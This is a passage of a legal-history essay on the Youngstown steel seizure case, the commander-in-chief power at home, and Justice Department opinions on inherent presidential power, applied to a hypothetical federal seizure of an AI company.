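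The comparison with a stay has other problems. A court grants a stay while a decision is pending, but Congress had no vote pending on the mills, and Truman told Congress that he did not think immediate action was essential. His order had no end date, so if Congress did nothing, the government would keep the mills until Sawyer judged that it no longer needed them. The order also let Sawyer change the wages that the companies and the union were fighting over.

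Frankfurter declined to consider a seizure for a "short, explicitly temporary period" that would end automatically, returning the property to its owners, unless Congress approved it. He did not say it would be lawful. But Vinson's argument is most defensible when applied to this kind of seizure, especially if Congress has passed no law on the subject and cannot meet in time.

Truman's order was also harder to defend because Congress had passed several relevant statutes. Vinson answered that none of them prohibited seizure. Congress had even authorized the seizure of plants that failed to fill certain defense orders, so he thought it could hardly object to seizing plants when the need was greater. He also accepted Perlman's argument that Truman had been free to use a procedure other than Taft-Hartley's.

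Frankfurter replied that the House had voted down a seizure amendment in 1947 by more than three to one. He treated that decision as part of the Taft-Hartley Act, as if Congress had told the president, "You may not seize." Burton thought the number of procedures Truman had tried made no difference, because none of them authorized this seizure. Vinson was right about the Act's wording, and a judge who looks only at the enacted text may find this his strongest point. But the majority had good evidence of what Congress intended, and Vinson said little about the 1947 vote.

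### Vinson's history, and Davis's old brief

Besides the earlier seizures of private plants, Vinson listed presidents who had acted first and left Congress to respond. One of his better examples was John Adams, who had Jonathan Robbins arrested under an extradition treaty although no statute said how to carry it out. John Marshall, then a member of the House, defended Adams by arguing that until Congress prescribed a method, the president should carry out the treaty by any means he had. But Marshall also said that Congress could "unquestionably" prescribe the method, and in 1952 the majority thought Congress had done so.

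Vinson also quoted several pages of a brief that John W. Davis, now the steel companies' lawyer, had written for the government in *Midwest Oil*. Davis had argued there that a president may have "a grave constitutional duty to act for the national protection" where no statute covers the situation. This was embarrassing for Davis but did not help Truman much, because Davis had added in the same brief that the power did not include authority "to disregard the wishes of Congress" once Congress had expressed them.

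### How later writers judged the case

Truman never accepted the decision. In his memoirs, which Korman quotes, he wrote that Vinson had "hit the nail right on the head". Paul thought the majority, and Jackson in particular, had never really answered Vinson's point about preserving the programs until Congress acted. Paul was partly right, because Jackson paid little attention to Truman's promise to obey Congress. But Jackson did argue that Congress could grant emergency powers with such "ease, expedition and safety" that presidents did not need to have them without a statute. Frankfurter answered Vinson more directly.

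William Rehnquist clerked for Jackson in 1952 and later became chief justice. In an October 2002 interview, which the Duquesne Law Review printed as part of *President Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (2003), he said he thought public opinion had influenced the outcome. Baldridge's claims had caused an outcry, and the Korean War demanded few sacrifices at home. Rehnquist also mentioned a view that the case might have come out differently in a declared war, and he considered Jackson's concurrence the case's main contribution. As a clerk, he did not attend the justices' conference, so his view of what influenced them is an informed guess.

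Patricia Bellia, a law professor, finds it hard to see why the case has such standing as legal doctrine. In a summary in Legal History Blog's *Bellia on the Steel Seizure Case* (2008), she points out that it left open the major question of whether a president can ever claim an emergency power that the Constitution's text does not mention. *The Supreme Court and Presidential Power* explains that Burton, Clark, Frankfurter and Jackson relied on Congress's opposition to seizure, so they did not have to say what they would have done without that opposition.

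### Counting the justices on emergency power

Their opinions still give some idea of what each justice thought about a president's power in an emergency on which Congress has not spoken.

| Justice | Vote on the seizure | Emergency power if Congress has not spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Vinson, Reed, Minton | For Truman | Yes, at least to save Congress's programs until it can act |
| Clark | Against | Yes, depending on how grave the emergency is |
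| Burton | Against | Left open for an invasion or attack |
| Frankfurter | Against | Left open |
| Jackson | Against | Some room for independent action, but no general emergency power |
| Black, Douglas | Against | No, at least for seizing an industry |

Of the six justices who voted against Truman, Clark was the clearest that presidents have emergency powers. He wrote that the Constitution gives a president "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency", and that the Constitution's survival might depend on it. As attorney general, he had called the president's inherent power in emergencies "exceedingly great" in a 1949 letter. Truman later called appointing Clark his biggest mistake, although Clark had come closer to agreeing with him than anyone else in the majority.

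Burton found no inherent power to seize the mills "under the present circumstances", which he called "not comparable to that of an imminent invasion or threatened attack". He did not say what a president could do in such an emergency. Frankfurter declined to consider "what powers the President would have had if there had been no legislation", and thought that saying anything about it would exceed his own authority.

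Jackson's position is the hardest to classify. He accepted that a president may sometimes act in a "zone of twilight" when Congress is silent, and he read the powers listed in Article II generously. But he refused to recognize a separate emergency power, writing that "such power either has no beginning or it has no end." To win his vote, a president would have needed to rely on one of the listed powers rather than on the emergency itself.

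Black wrote that the framers gave the lawmaking power to Congress alone "in both good and bad times". Under that rule, seizing an industry is making law, so a president cannot do it on his own, whether or not Congress has addressed the subject. Douglas agreed. Both left open some questions about what a president may do in a war. Black set aside cases about commanders in a theater of war, and Douglas put wartime seizures connected with military operations in a different category.

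Four justices accepted some emergency power, two rejected it for the seizure of an industry, and three avoided a full answer. A future president could fairly say that Youngstown does not rule out every emergency seizure, but not that the Court approved one, because three of the four were dissenters and Clark did not need his remarks on emergency power to reach his result. Burton, Frankfurter and Jackson also joined Black's opinion, giving it five votes. An owner's lawyer could therefore cite Black's broad rule as the majority's view, and the president's lawyer would have to show that the separate opinions narrowed it.

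Truman needed two more votes. Charles Hileman, Burton's clerk, recalled that people at the time believed Clark would probably have followed Burton if Burton had supported the president, giving Truman a majority of five. That may be so, but Clark's opinion gives a separate reason for his vote. He thought a president must follow the procedures Congress has laid down for "the type of crisis" at hand, and he found three statutes that applied.

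Burton reasoned similarly. The Taft-Hartley Act covered strikes that affected all or a substantial part of an industry and would "imperil the national health or safety", and he thought the steel strike fit that description. Truman's lawyers therefore strengthened the case that the strike fell under this statute when they stressed how dangerous it was, and Congress had passed the statute without a power to seize.

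## How far does the commander-in-chief power reach inside the United States?

Truman signed the steel order as commander in chief, and his lawyers defended it by citing cases about army officers on campaign. Under those cases, an army may take private property without a statute, but only in an urgent military emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to apply them to a strike at home.

### Black on the theater of war

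A theater of war is the region where armies are fighting. Commanders there have wide powers because they often cannot wait for a legislature to act before burning a bridge or taking a wagon. A president could argue that the theater has grown as war has changed, since troops in Korea depended on steel made in Pennsylvania.

Black was willing to assume that the theater of war was "an expanding concept", but he thought seizing plants to prevent a strike was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

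Justice Black gave the commander-in-chief argument one paragraph and never said where a theater of war ends. His answer depended more on why the president seized the mills than on how far they were from the front. He did not discuss whether a president could take over a plant because enemy troops were about to reach it, and Justice Burton expressly left that question open.

### Jackson on command of the country

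Jackson complained that people cited the president's title of commander in chief to support any action involving force, as if it covered everything an army or navy can do. He agreed that the title puts the armed forces under the president and that Congress cannot take that command away, but only Congress can provide and supply the forces.

Jackson found further support in the Third Amendment, which forbids the army to house soldiers in a private home in peacetime without the owner's consent, and allows it in wartime only in a way "prescribed by law". If a president needs a statute to house soldiers in a private home during a war, he would presumably need one to seize a steel mill. Jackson also pointed out that Congress decides when to call up the militia against rebellion or invasion. He concluded that the president is not "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

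Jackson wanted to preserve the president's control of military operations, and he would have read the command power as generously as possible when a president used force "against the outside world". He would not have given it that reading when a president turned force inward because of "a lawful economic struggle between industry and labor", though he treated rebellion as a different matter. In his view, the military has no right to seize property without legal authority just because it considers the property important or even essential.

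Officials who wanted to take over an AI company would probably begin by showing that the armed forces could not do without its models. Under Justice Jackson's reasoning in his Youngstown concurrence, that would be a reason to ask Congress for a law. Taking a data center from its American owner would be an exercise of power at home, although it is harder to separate force used at home from force used abroad when the same data center serves customers in Ohio and helps soldiers choose targets overseas.

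### The warning about foreign ventures

The government also argued in its brief that Truman sent troops to Korea under his own constitutional powers, and that this gave him "affirmative power" to seize the steel the troops needed. Jackson thought no doctrine could be more "sinister and alarming". Presidents conduct foreign affairs with little outside control, and often in secret. If sending troops abroad gave them new powers over industry, they could "vastly enlarge" their control of the country by starting "some foreign venture".

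Jackson did not decide whether the Korean War was lawful. He thought supplying the army was a matter for Congress even if the conflict was a real war, so his warning doesn't depend on what counts as a war.

The reach of the commander-in-chief power inside the United States has become a more relevant question as presidents have used force abroad without Congress. *A Different Approach to War Powers Regulation* (Super 2026) argues that Trump's attacks on Venezuela and Iran "sound the death knell" for Congress's right to declare war, which had been weakening for decades. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* draws on Jackson's opinion to discuss the Venezuela operation. If Congress can no longer keep a president from starting a war, it is more important that the war not give the president new power over American companies.

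### A conquered port and an open court

The distinction between power abroad and power at home was already a century old. American forces captured the Mexican port of Tampico in 1846, and President James Polk had officers collect customs duties there. The following year a schooner carried goods from Tampico to Philadelphia, where the customs collector charged the duty on foreign imports. The importers paid under protest and sued for a refund, arguing that Tampico had become an American port.

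They lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fleming v. Page* (1850). Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed that other nations had to treat Tampico as American territory while the army held it. But he held that a president could not extend American law or move the country's borders by conquest, because a president's power in war is "purely military".

Taney accepted that Polk's officers could charge duties at Tampico without an act of Congress, because the duties were a weapon against an enemy. The attorney general, defending the collector, conceded that the president could not have raised revenue that way at a port inside the United States.

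Ex parte Milligan (1866) concerned military power inside the country. Lambdin Milligan had lived in Indiana for twenty years and had never served in the army. Soldiers arrested him at home in October 1864, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for plotting to seize arsenals and free prisoners of war.

The government told the U.S. Supreme Court that a president's wartime powers "must be without limit", at least where Congress had not restrained them. It called most of the Bill of Rights "peace provisions". It also claimed that Indiana was part of the theater of military operations because it lay in a military district and the enemy had threatened to invade it.

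All nine justices agreed that Milligan should go free. Justice David Davis, writing for five of them, noted that Indiana's courts were open and that any troops gathered there would fight somewhere else. He wrote that martial law "cannot arise from a threatened invasion." In his view, it requires an actual invasion or civil war that has closed the courts, applies only where the fighting is, and ends when the courts reopen. Chief Justice Salmon Chase and three colleagues thought Congress could have authorized military trials in Indiana but had not, so they too denied that the president could hold them without Congress.

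*Milligan* was about a criminal trial, not property, and the justices ruled after the war, when freeing Milligan carried little risk. The Court was more accommodating in the middle of the Second World War. Teaching American History's *Ex parte Milligan* notes that in 1942 the Court let the president try an American captured as a German spy before a military tribunal. But that decision treated the man as an enemy combatant, which the owners of an American company are not. The owners could still use Davis's reasoning to argue that a president cannot create a theater of war by designating a military district.

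### When an army may take property

The trader Manuel Harmony left Missouri before he knew that the Mexican War had begun. The army let him follow it and trade in the places it captured. When he refused to join a march of about 300 miles to Chihuahua, Colonel Alexander Doniphan had Colonel David Mitchell force him to come. The army used Harmony's wagons and mules in a battle on the way and lost most of the mules. Harmony had to leave his goods in Chihuahua, where the Mexican authorities confiscated them. He sued Mitchell, and a jury awarded him $90,806.44.

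In *Mitchell v. Harmony*, Taney wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that an officer may take property to keep it from the enemy or for public use only if the danger is "immediate and impending", or the need is so urgent that the civil authorities would act too late. The officer may rely on reasonable information that later proves wrong, but he must show what the emergency was, and a jury decides whether it was serious enough. Taney rejected the argument by Mitchell's lawyer that an officer who honestly believed a seizure was necessary should not have to defend that belief in court.

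Nobody was threatening Doniphan's camp. He wanted the wagons "to insure the success of a distant and hazardous expedition", a motive Taney thought patriotic but not a justification for taking them. Being far from home gave Doniphan no extra power over an American's property, and Mitchell could not excuse himself by producing Doniphan's order. Under Fleming, fighting abroad gave the president power over conquered Mexicans, but Harmony's case shows that this power did not extend to American citizens there.

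The Civil War steamboat case, United States v. Russell, shows the army using the power lawfully. In 1863 and 1864, quartermasters at St. Louis and New Orleans ordered Russell's three boats to carry government freight. One period of service lasted 26 days and another 60. The boats kept their crews, and the army returned them when it no longer needed them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a $41,355 award to Russell.

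Justice Nathan Clifford worded the test more strictly than Taney had, requiring that the army have no other source of supply and need the particular property it takes. His examples included materials to fortify a post about to be attacked, food for a starving army, and transport for reinforcements that distant troops desperately needed.

But Clifford applied this test leniently. The government argued only that the lower court had no jurisdiction over Russell's claim, not that its own officers had acted unlawfully. Nobody challenged the emergency, and Clifford accepted it largely because the orders contained the phrase "imperative military necessity". A president's lawyer could cite *Russell* as a case in which an officer's word was enough to justify taking property in a city the Union already controlled. The owner's lawyer would reply that Russell had obeyed at once and only wanted to be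 paid.

### Destroying property in war

The government may owe nothing if it destroys property to keep it from an enemy. In December 1941, as Japanese forces advanced on Manila, the U.S. Army told several oil companies that it was requisitioning their storage depots. Army engineers wrecked the depots on December 31, while Japanese troops were entering the city. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the depots.

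In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), decided six months after *Youngstown*, Vinson wrote for seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that the Constitution did not require payment for oil depots because the army had destroyed them instead of taking them for its own use. He compared this to pulling down houses to stop a fire. He quoted an older case's account of the Lord Mayor of London in 1666, who would not order forty wooden houses pulled down for fear of being sued, and half the city was lost.

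Douglas and Black dissented. They did not doubt that the army could destroy the depots, but thought the public should pay for property sacrificed to win a war. The companies had also accepted the army's right to destroy the depots, so the case settled only who bore the loss. Under Vinson's reasoning, an AI developer might receive no compensation if soldiers wiped its servers as an invader approached, but it would have a better claim if the soldiers kept the servers and ran its models.

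### Prakash and Yoo

These cases do not settle whether the president has general war powers inside the country when Congress has not acted. In *The Sweeping Domestic War Powers of Congress*, Prakash (2015) argues that such powers belong to Congress. His main evidence comes from the Revolutionary War, when national and state legislatures authorized property seizures, military trials of civilians and even temporary dictatorships. If commanders had already held these powers, the legislatures would have had little reason to grant them. He thinks the Constitution gives Congress similar authority, chiefly through the Necessary and Proper Clause.

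In a later article, Prakash argues that the Commander-in-Chief Clause gives a president only the limited powers of a general and an admiral. Early presidents signed detailed laws regulating military operations and never objected that Congress was interfering with their command. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, the article rejects the modern view that the clause gives presidents emergency powers in wartime.

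John Yoo, a law professor who worked in the Justice Department after September 11, reads the clause much more broadly. According to *A look at the conflict involving the president's military powers* (2018), he believes that Congress violates the clause when it tries to control the military against the president's wishes, because a president must be able to give commands freely. Memoranda he wrote in office went further. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the memoranda, says they exempted military operations against terrorists inside the United States from the Fifth Amendment's due process requirement.

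Both sides rely on history because the constitutional text settles so little. In *Executive Power and the Discipline of History*, a review of three of Yoo's books, Mortenson calls the relevant text "cryptic" and in some places absent. Lincoln is the best example for defenders of presidential power. Prakash himself opens his article with Lincoln's statement that rebellion or invasion can make some otherwise unconstitutional measures constitutional. Lincoln also freed enslaved people by proclamation in 1863, citing his power as commander in chief. Because the slave states treated those people as property, this was by far the largest action affecting property that any president has taken under the clause.

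The Emancipation Proclamation is less useful to a president who wants to take over an American company. Lincoln used it to weaken an enemy's ability to fight. He applied it only to areas in rebellion and left out the loyal slave states, where he did not think he could justify it as a war measure. Congress had already passed laws to free people enslaved by rebels.

Prakash's evidence has a weakness too. There was no president during the Revolutionary War, and the framers created a stronger executive partly because they were unhappy with government by legislature. A defender of presidential power can argue that they meant the president to have some of the emergency authority that Congress had previously had to delegate. But the Constitution gives Congress the powers to raise armies, tax and spend, which is hard to explain if the framers meant to transfer control of the wartime economy to the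 president.

Later practice also favors Prakash on economic questions. *The Power to Wage War Successfully* studies a 1917 defense of wartime power by Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice. Hughes defended the draft and intrusive federal regulation of the economy, both of which mainly raised questions about what Congress could do at home. Even during a world war, the best-known constitutional defense of the government's actions relied on powers that Congress had used.

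Yoo's view of Youngstown is little help to a president who wants to seize a company. Griffin (2008), in *A "Domestic" Case?*, recalls that almost everyone criticized the August 2002 torture memorandum, which Yoo wrote, for not citing the case. Yoo later answered that Youngstown was about Congress's exclusive power to make law on labor disputes, not about military strategy in war. That answer defends a broad presidential power over interrogation and battle plans by conceding that domestic industry is different. A president who agreed with everything Yoo says about commanding troops would still need another argument for taking control of a company.

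Prakash's position still leaves owners exposed to action by Congress. In *Speaking with a Different Voice*, he argues that military trials of civilians can be constitutional, disagreeing with Justice Davis's opinion in *Milligan*. Under his theory, Congress could do a great deal to an AI company in a domestic war, but the president would have to wait for Congress to act.

### What a lawful military taking would require

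Even on Prakash's view, an officer facing an attack could probably take property without a statute. The old cases treat urgent necessity as a defense to trespass, much as it is for someone who pulls down a house in the path of a fire, so the officer would not need a broad theory of presidential power. The government would have to meet five conditions to use this defense.

The first condition is place. Milligan confines military rule to the area of actual fighting, but Russell's boats were in cities the Union held. Property probably meets the condition if troops in or near combat need it at once. A computer in Virginia could qualify if soldiers under fire depended on it and were about to lose access. A rival country's progress in a laboratory would not be enough.

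The danger must also be imminent. Doniphan's argument failed because he took the wagons to improve his chances in a future campaign, not to meet a threat to his camp. A president who took over a company to make the armed forces stronger next year would be making much the same argument.

Necessity is harder to prove when seizing a company than when seizing a wagon. The army would have to show that it needed that particular property, had no other source, and had no time to buy it, use an existing statute or ask Congress. If another developer could supply a comparable model, the claim would fail under Clifford's wording. Under Taney's decision, a court would decide whether the necessity existed, and a president's sincere belief in the emergency would not be enough.

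A seizure may last only as long as the emergency. Clifford allowed the army to meet its needs "for the moment", and the army returned the steamboats to their owner weeks later. Hughes could not determine when wartime economic powers should end after 1918, and a seizure with no end date would raise the same problem. Truman's order had no end date, so it would have been doubtful on this ground even if the mills had been near the front.

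Finally, the government must pay in full for what it uses. A promise to pay does not excuse failing one of the other conditions. An officer who takes property without a real emergency is a trespasser, which is why Harmony could collect from Mitchell personally. Modern law shields federal officials from most such claims, so an owner today would do better to ask a judge to order the property returned, as the steel companies did.

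## What has the Justice Department said about inherent power over domestic industry?

A president who wanted to take over a company would normally first ask the Justice Department whether the law allowed it. Between 1939 and 1952, the department's lawyers made strong claims of inherent presidential power. In later disputes over private business, they relied on statutes but did not renounce the older claims.

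### Who has to follow the department's opinions

Since 1789 the attorney general has had a duty to advise the president and department heads on the law. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) now writes most of the formal opinions. The Justice Department's *Supplemental Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel* (2013) describes them as advice to the president, the attorney general and other executive officers about their official duties. By long custom, executive agencies treat these opinions as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Courts, Congress and private companies do not have to follow them.

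A Justice Department opinion can still matter a great deal before a court rules. It reassures officials who might otherwise refuse to carry out a legally doubtful order, and they have little reason to fear prosecution because the department that advised them would have to bring the charges. The owner of a seized company would then have to obey or sue.

In April 2026, American Oversight, a group that sues for government documents, challenged an OLC memorandum about the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official records. A federal judge issued an emergency order in May. An AI company might not have weeks to wait for a court order, since officials could copy its model weights in far less time. It also might not know the government's legal reasoning, because the OLC does not publish all its opinions.

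### Murphy's letter and Clark's

On September 8, 1939, a week after Germany invaded Poland, Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed a "limited" national emergency. He cited no statute and did not say which emergency powers he was using, as Fletcher points out in *Roosevelt's 'Limited' National Emergency*. The Senate asked Attorney General Frank Murphy what powers a president had in an emergency or a war.

Murphy replied on October 4 in a letter the Senate received as the Justice Department's *Executive powers under national emergency* (1939). He declined to give a formal legal opinion, since attorneys general advise the executive branch, but he sent a list of statutes. He added that the president had other powers under the Constitution, because a constitutional duty carries with it the power needed to perform it. In his view nobody had defined these powers exactly, and nobody could, because they depended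 on the circumstances.

Murphy did not claim a power to seize factories. But a power that nobody can define is easy for government lawyers to invoke, and Jackson in 1941 and Biddle in 1944 both defended actual seizures partly on constitutional grounds.

Tom Clark, Truman's attorney general, went further in February 1949. The administration wanted Congress to replace the Taft-Hartley Act with a law that did not mention injunctions against emergency strikes. Clark wrote to the Senate labor committee that the president's inherent power in national emergencies would let the government go to court without such a provision. He cited Murphy's letter and a 1947 Supreme Court decision against the mine workers' union. Neither gave him much support, because Murphy had offered little authority for his own statement and the government had been running the mines under a statute in the 1947 case.

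Truman endorsed Clark's memorandum at a press conference on February 4, though he said he did not mind Congress "spelling out" the power. Preis (1949), writing in the Trotskyist press, called this a dictatorial claim that no earlier president had dared to make without specific legal authority. That overlooks Debs, in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a strike without relying on a statute authorizing the government's suit. Senator Wayne Morse, quoted in Green (1949), made a better political point when he accused the administration of telling labor that it opposed injunctions while telling the public that it could get them anyway.

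Clark was claiming less power than Truman claimed three years later, because an injunction needs a judge's agreement and leaves the owner in control of the business. Clark was also describing what a president could do if Congress repealed the Taft-Hartley procedure, which Truman had used when he told Clark to seek an injunction (Truman 1948). That procedure was still law in 1952, and Clark voted against Truman partly because of it, so his vote is easier to reconcile with his letter than it first appears.

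### Relying on statutes after 1952

Losing the steel case changed how the department defended presidents in court. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter ordered government contractors to follow his wage and price standards, and unions sued. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, compared the dispute with Youngstown in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). Truman's lawyers had argued from inherent powers, but Carter's relied entirely on a 1949 procurement statute. The court upheld the order as a reasonable use of the statute.

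The OLC took the same approach when officials feared that Iran would cut off oil to American allies. In January 1981 it advised that an emergency statute could let the president make American companies ship oil they had acquired abroad to particular countries, in particular quantities. The Justice Department (1981) opinion accepted substantial control over private business, but only where there was a foreign interest in the oil, because the statute required one.

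### The 1982 energy memorandum

In 1982 Congress passed a bill giving the president standby power to allocate oil and control its price in a serious shortage, but Ronald Reagan vetoed it. Congress then passed a law requiring him to list the powers he already had. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) prepared the response, *Legal Authorities Available to the President to Respond to a Severe Energy Supply Interruption* (1982), and Theodore Olson, the head of the office, signed it on November 15.

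The memorandum found many powers over private supplies in existing statutes:

- The president could make companies fill orders needed for national defense before they served other customers.
- The government could require importers and refiners to store up to 3 percent of what they had imported or refined the year before.
- In a severe shortage, the president could order faster production from some private oil fields.

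It also found gaps. The Defense Production Act did not let the president ration gasoline among consumers without approval from Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers property with a foreign interest, probably did not reach property in the United States wholly owned by an American company. The Defense Production Act had once expressly authorized price controls, but Congress let those provisions expire in 1953, and the office warned that a court might therefore refuse to find the same power in the act's general wording. Frankfurter had drawn a similar inference about seizure in 1952.

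The office addressed inherent power in a footnote, saying it could not discuss "whatever inherent constitutional powers the President may have" in a future petroleum emergency because their "existence or scope" depended on the particular situation. It cited the page of Jackson's Youngstown concurrence on presidents who act without Congress or against it, rather than Black's opinion for the Court.

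The footnote preserved the claim, but the office was more cautious than Murphy, who had been sure that such powers existed and unsure only of their extent. It may have been cautious partly because it read Congress's request as being about statutes. Still, Reagan had just turned down a power to allocate private oil, and if the office was confident that he had it anyway, this was an obvious place to say so. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, the office defended the presidency, saying it was unconstitutional for several provisions to let Congress block executive action without passing a law.

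The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the memorandum the following March in *Analysis of Department of Justice Memorandum Concerning President's Statutory Authorities* (1983) and found it generally complete and accurate. It concluded that, apart from one limited provision of the Defense Production Act, the president had no general authority to allocate oil or control its price in the civilian market. It also reported that oil industry lawyers had privately warned the administration that companies would sue over some of its readings of the statutes. Companies would presumably have sued even faster if the president had claimed inherent power to fill the gaps.

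### Chamber of Commerce v. Reich

The next large dispute, like Carter's, concerned companies that sold to the government. In March 1995 President Bill Clinton barred federal agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawfully striking workers. The order covered contracts over $100,000. Federal contractors and subcontractors then employed about 26 million people, or 22 percent of the labor force. Congress had considered banning the practice throughout the economy but had not done so.

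The Justice Department's OLC defended the order in *Authority to Issue Executive Order on Government Procurement* (1995). It quoted Black's rule on the sources of a president's power and then described Clinton's authority as "statutory", relying on the same procurement act that Carter had used. Clinton had found that replacing strikers lengthened disputes and deprived employers of experienced staff, which could make their goods worse or late. The office thought this connected the order closely enough to economy and efficiency, the purposes of the act.

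It also dismissed the failed bills, reasoning that a bill cannot take away an existing power unless Congress enacts it. That argument is good if a statute already gives the president the power, but it would have helped Truman much less because he had no such statute.

Relying on a statute also made judicial review less likely. In Dalton v. Specter (1994), the Supreme Court distinguished claims that a president violated the Constitution from claims that a president exceeded a statute, and it made the second kind harder to bring. The Court treated Youngstown differently because Truman's lawyers had admitted that no statute authorized the seizure. The OLC concluded that judges probably could not review Clinton's judgment about efficient procurement. A government that wants to avoid review therefore has a reason to cite even a doubtful statute instead of inherent power.

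The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996). The government argued that the law on challenging federal agencies did not apply because the president is not an agency. But the business groups had sued the Secretary of Labor, Robert Reich, much as the steel companies had sued Secretary Sawyer. The court held that it could review the order and that the order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which protected an employer's right to hire permanent replacements in an economic strike.

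The government had conceded that a president could not issue an order that conflicted with a prohibition in the labor act or any other statute. When it asked for a rehearing, it argued for the first time that a clause in the procurement act made authority under that act "paramount" over other laws. The D.C. Circuit found this inconsistent with the concession. Even after losing, the department relied on a statute and did not claim that the Constitution let Clinton override the labor act. A later administration could reply that the concession covered only orders under the procurement act, but it would still be awkward to explain in a seizure case.

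The administration made a military argument in public, but the OLC memorandum did not rely on Clinton's powers as commander in chief. Reich said that American troops in Bosnia should not have to drive on "tires made by rookies and replacement workers", according to the Deseret News' *Ruling a blow to striking workers*. The tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone was one of the plaintiffs.

The government has more freedom when it acts like an ordinary customer. The D.C. Circuit (2003) read Reich as applying when the government uses its contracts to regulate, not when it makes a choice any buyer might make. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* notes that some courts and commentators think presidents have inherent authority over procurement. Even if presidents have this authority, choosing a supplier is very different from running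 a company, and a company can refuse the government's terms.

### The secret draft orders

Officials also prepare unsigned executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president could put into effect as soon as a disaster occurred. These are called presidential emergency action documents. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter limits on emergency powers, traces them to the Eisenhower administration's plans for responding to a nuclear attack. It reports that none has ever been declassified or leaked.

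The public knows of the documents only through papers about them. Official reports from the 1960s indicate that some drafts let the president detain "dangerous persons", suspend habeas corpus and censor the news. The Brennan Center for Justice found that at least some of the most disturbing features survived in 2008. It had obtained about 500 pages of records, while the government withheld another 6,000, according to Vice's *Emergency action documents show how the White House plans for apocalypse*. The released papers disclose little. For example, the George W. Bush Library's *Withdrawn/Redacted Material* (2022) identifies one withheld executive order only by the label D-701 and its length of two pages.

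One detail that concerns private industry is that the Bush administration's review of the drafts after September 11 focused partly on a law that lets a president take over or shut down communications networks in wartime. Hot Air's *Documents shed light on secret U.S. plans for apocalyptic scenarios* (2022) reproduces a New York Times report that the government may have written or revised an order under this law as communications networks grew. Such an order would again depend on a statute. The withheld drafts might rely on inherent power, but the released papers do not show whether they do. Preparing an order in advance would save a president time without adding any legal authority.

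### Fisher's objection and Barr's reply

Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar who advised Congress for four decades, rejects the idea of inherent power. He accepts that presidents have implied powers, because those must derive from the Constitution's text, which also limits them. He thinks inherent power, which supposedly belongs to the presidency by its nature, has no such limit and defeats the purpose of a written constitution. For emergencies, he prefers Lincoln's example of acting first and then asking Congress to approve.

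Murphy would have answered that he was describing implied powers, since he derived them from the president's duties. Fisher's objection then depends on how closely the power must fit the duty. Guarding a judge fits the duty to execute the laws fairly closely, but running a steel company does not, and Clark, who referred to emergencies in general, hardly identified a duty at all.

In a 2019 lecture, Attorney General William Barr gave a broader defense, arguing that the executive must be able to act quickly when the law is silent or inadequate, as in plagues and natural disasters. A president acting where the law is silent would fall into Jackson's second category, but the claim that a law is inadequate is more troublesome because Truman made the same complaint about the Taft-Hartley Act. Fletcher suggests that Barr's belief in an inherent power to respond to a crisis may explain why Trump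 claimed "total" authority during the 2020 pandemic.

Barr was speaking in a lecture, which agencies did not have to follow, and he did not claim a power to take over companies. In its 2001 memoranda on terrorism, the OLC made very broad formal claims, but they concerned military force rather than control of private business. The department's claim in Trump v. Illinois also concerned military force.

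## How did the courts receive claims of wartime power after September 11?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, government lawyers made their broadest claims of inherent power since the steel case. They argued that President George W. Bush could use soldiers against suspects inside the United States, imprison citizens without trial and wiretap international calls without a warrant. Bush could also rely on a statute, which Congress passed on September 14, authorizing "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons he determined to be behind the attacks. Judges mostly decided the resulting cases by asking what that law and earlier ones allowed.

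### The October 2001 memorandum

On October 23, 2001, OLC lawyers Yoo and Delahunty advised the White House and the Pentagon that the president could order military operations against terrorists at home without a statute (*Authority for Use of Military Force To Combat Terrorist Activities*, 2001). They had in mind shooting down hijacked airliners, controlling traffic into a city, and attacking apartment buildings or offices where terrorists might be hiding.

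Like Hamilton, they read the Vesting Clause broadly, and they held that it gives the president power to respond to an attack. They quoted Murphy's 1939 letter. In a footnote, they listed Theodore Roosevelt's plan to have troops run the coal mines alongside cases in which presidents had actually sent troops. They did not cite Youngstown anywhere in the 37 pages. Stopping an attack is different from running a steel mill, and they could have argued this, but they never explained where the power would end.

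They also thought that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, would not apply to these operations. In their view, a commander with credible information about a hidden weapon could seal an apartment building, then search and question everyone inside. Freedom of speech and the press might also have to yield to the "overriding need to wage war successfully".

On property, Yoo and Delahunty quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Yakus v. United States* (1944) that the government "may summarily requisition property immediately needed for the prosecution of the war". *Yakus* concerned price controls that Congress had enacted, so it doesn't show that a president can requisition property without Congress. They also reasoned from *Caltex* that if the army may destroy property in an emergency, it may surely search and temporarily seize it. But the army in *Caltex* never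 proposed to keep the oil depots and run them.

According to former officials, Vice President Dick Cheney and others relied on the memorandum in 2002 when they urged Bush to send soldiers to arrest terrorism suspects near Buffalo. Bush left the arrests to the FBI.

### What the department took back

Steven Bradbury, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) at the end of Bush's presidency, disavowed much of this advice on October 6, 2008. In *October 23, 2001 OLC Opinion Addressing the Domestic Use of Military Force* (2008), he urged caution before relying on the 2001 memorandum "in any respect". He wrote that the Fourth Amendment is "fully applicable" to military operations at home, and that the memorandum's passage on speech and other liberties was too broad to have any authority. He also rejected several of its conclusions about the Posse Comitatus Act and the Insurrection Act. He did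 not include among the rejected conclusions the claim that a president may use force at home without a statute.

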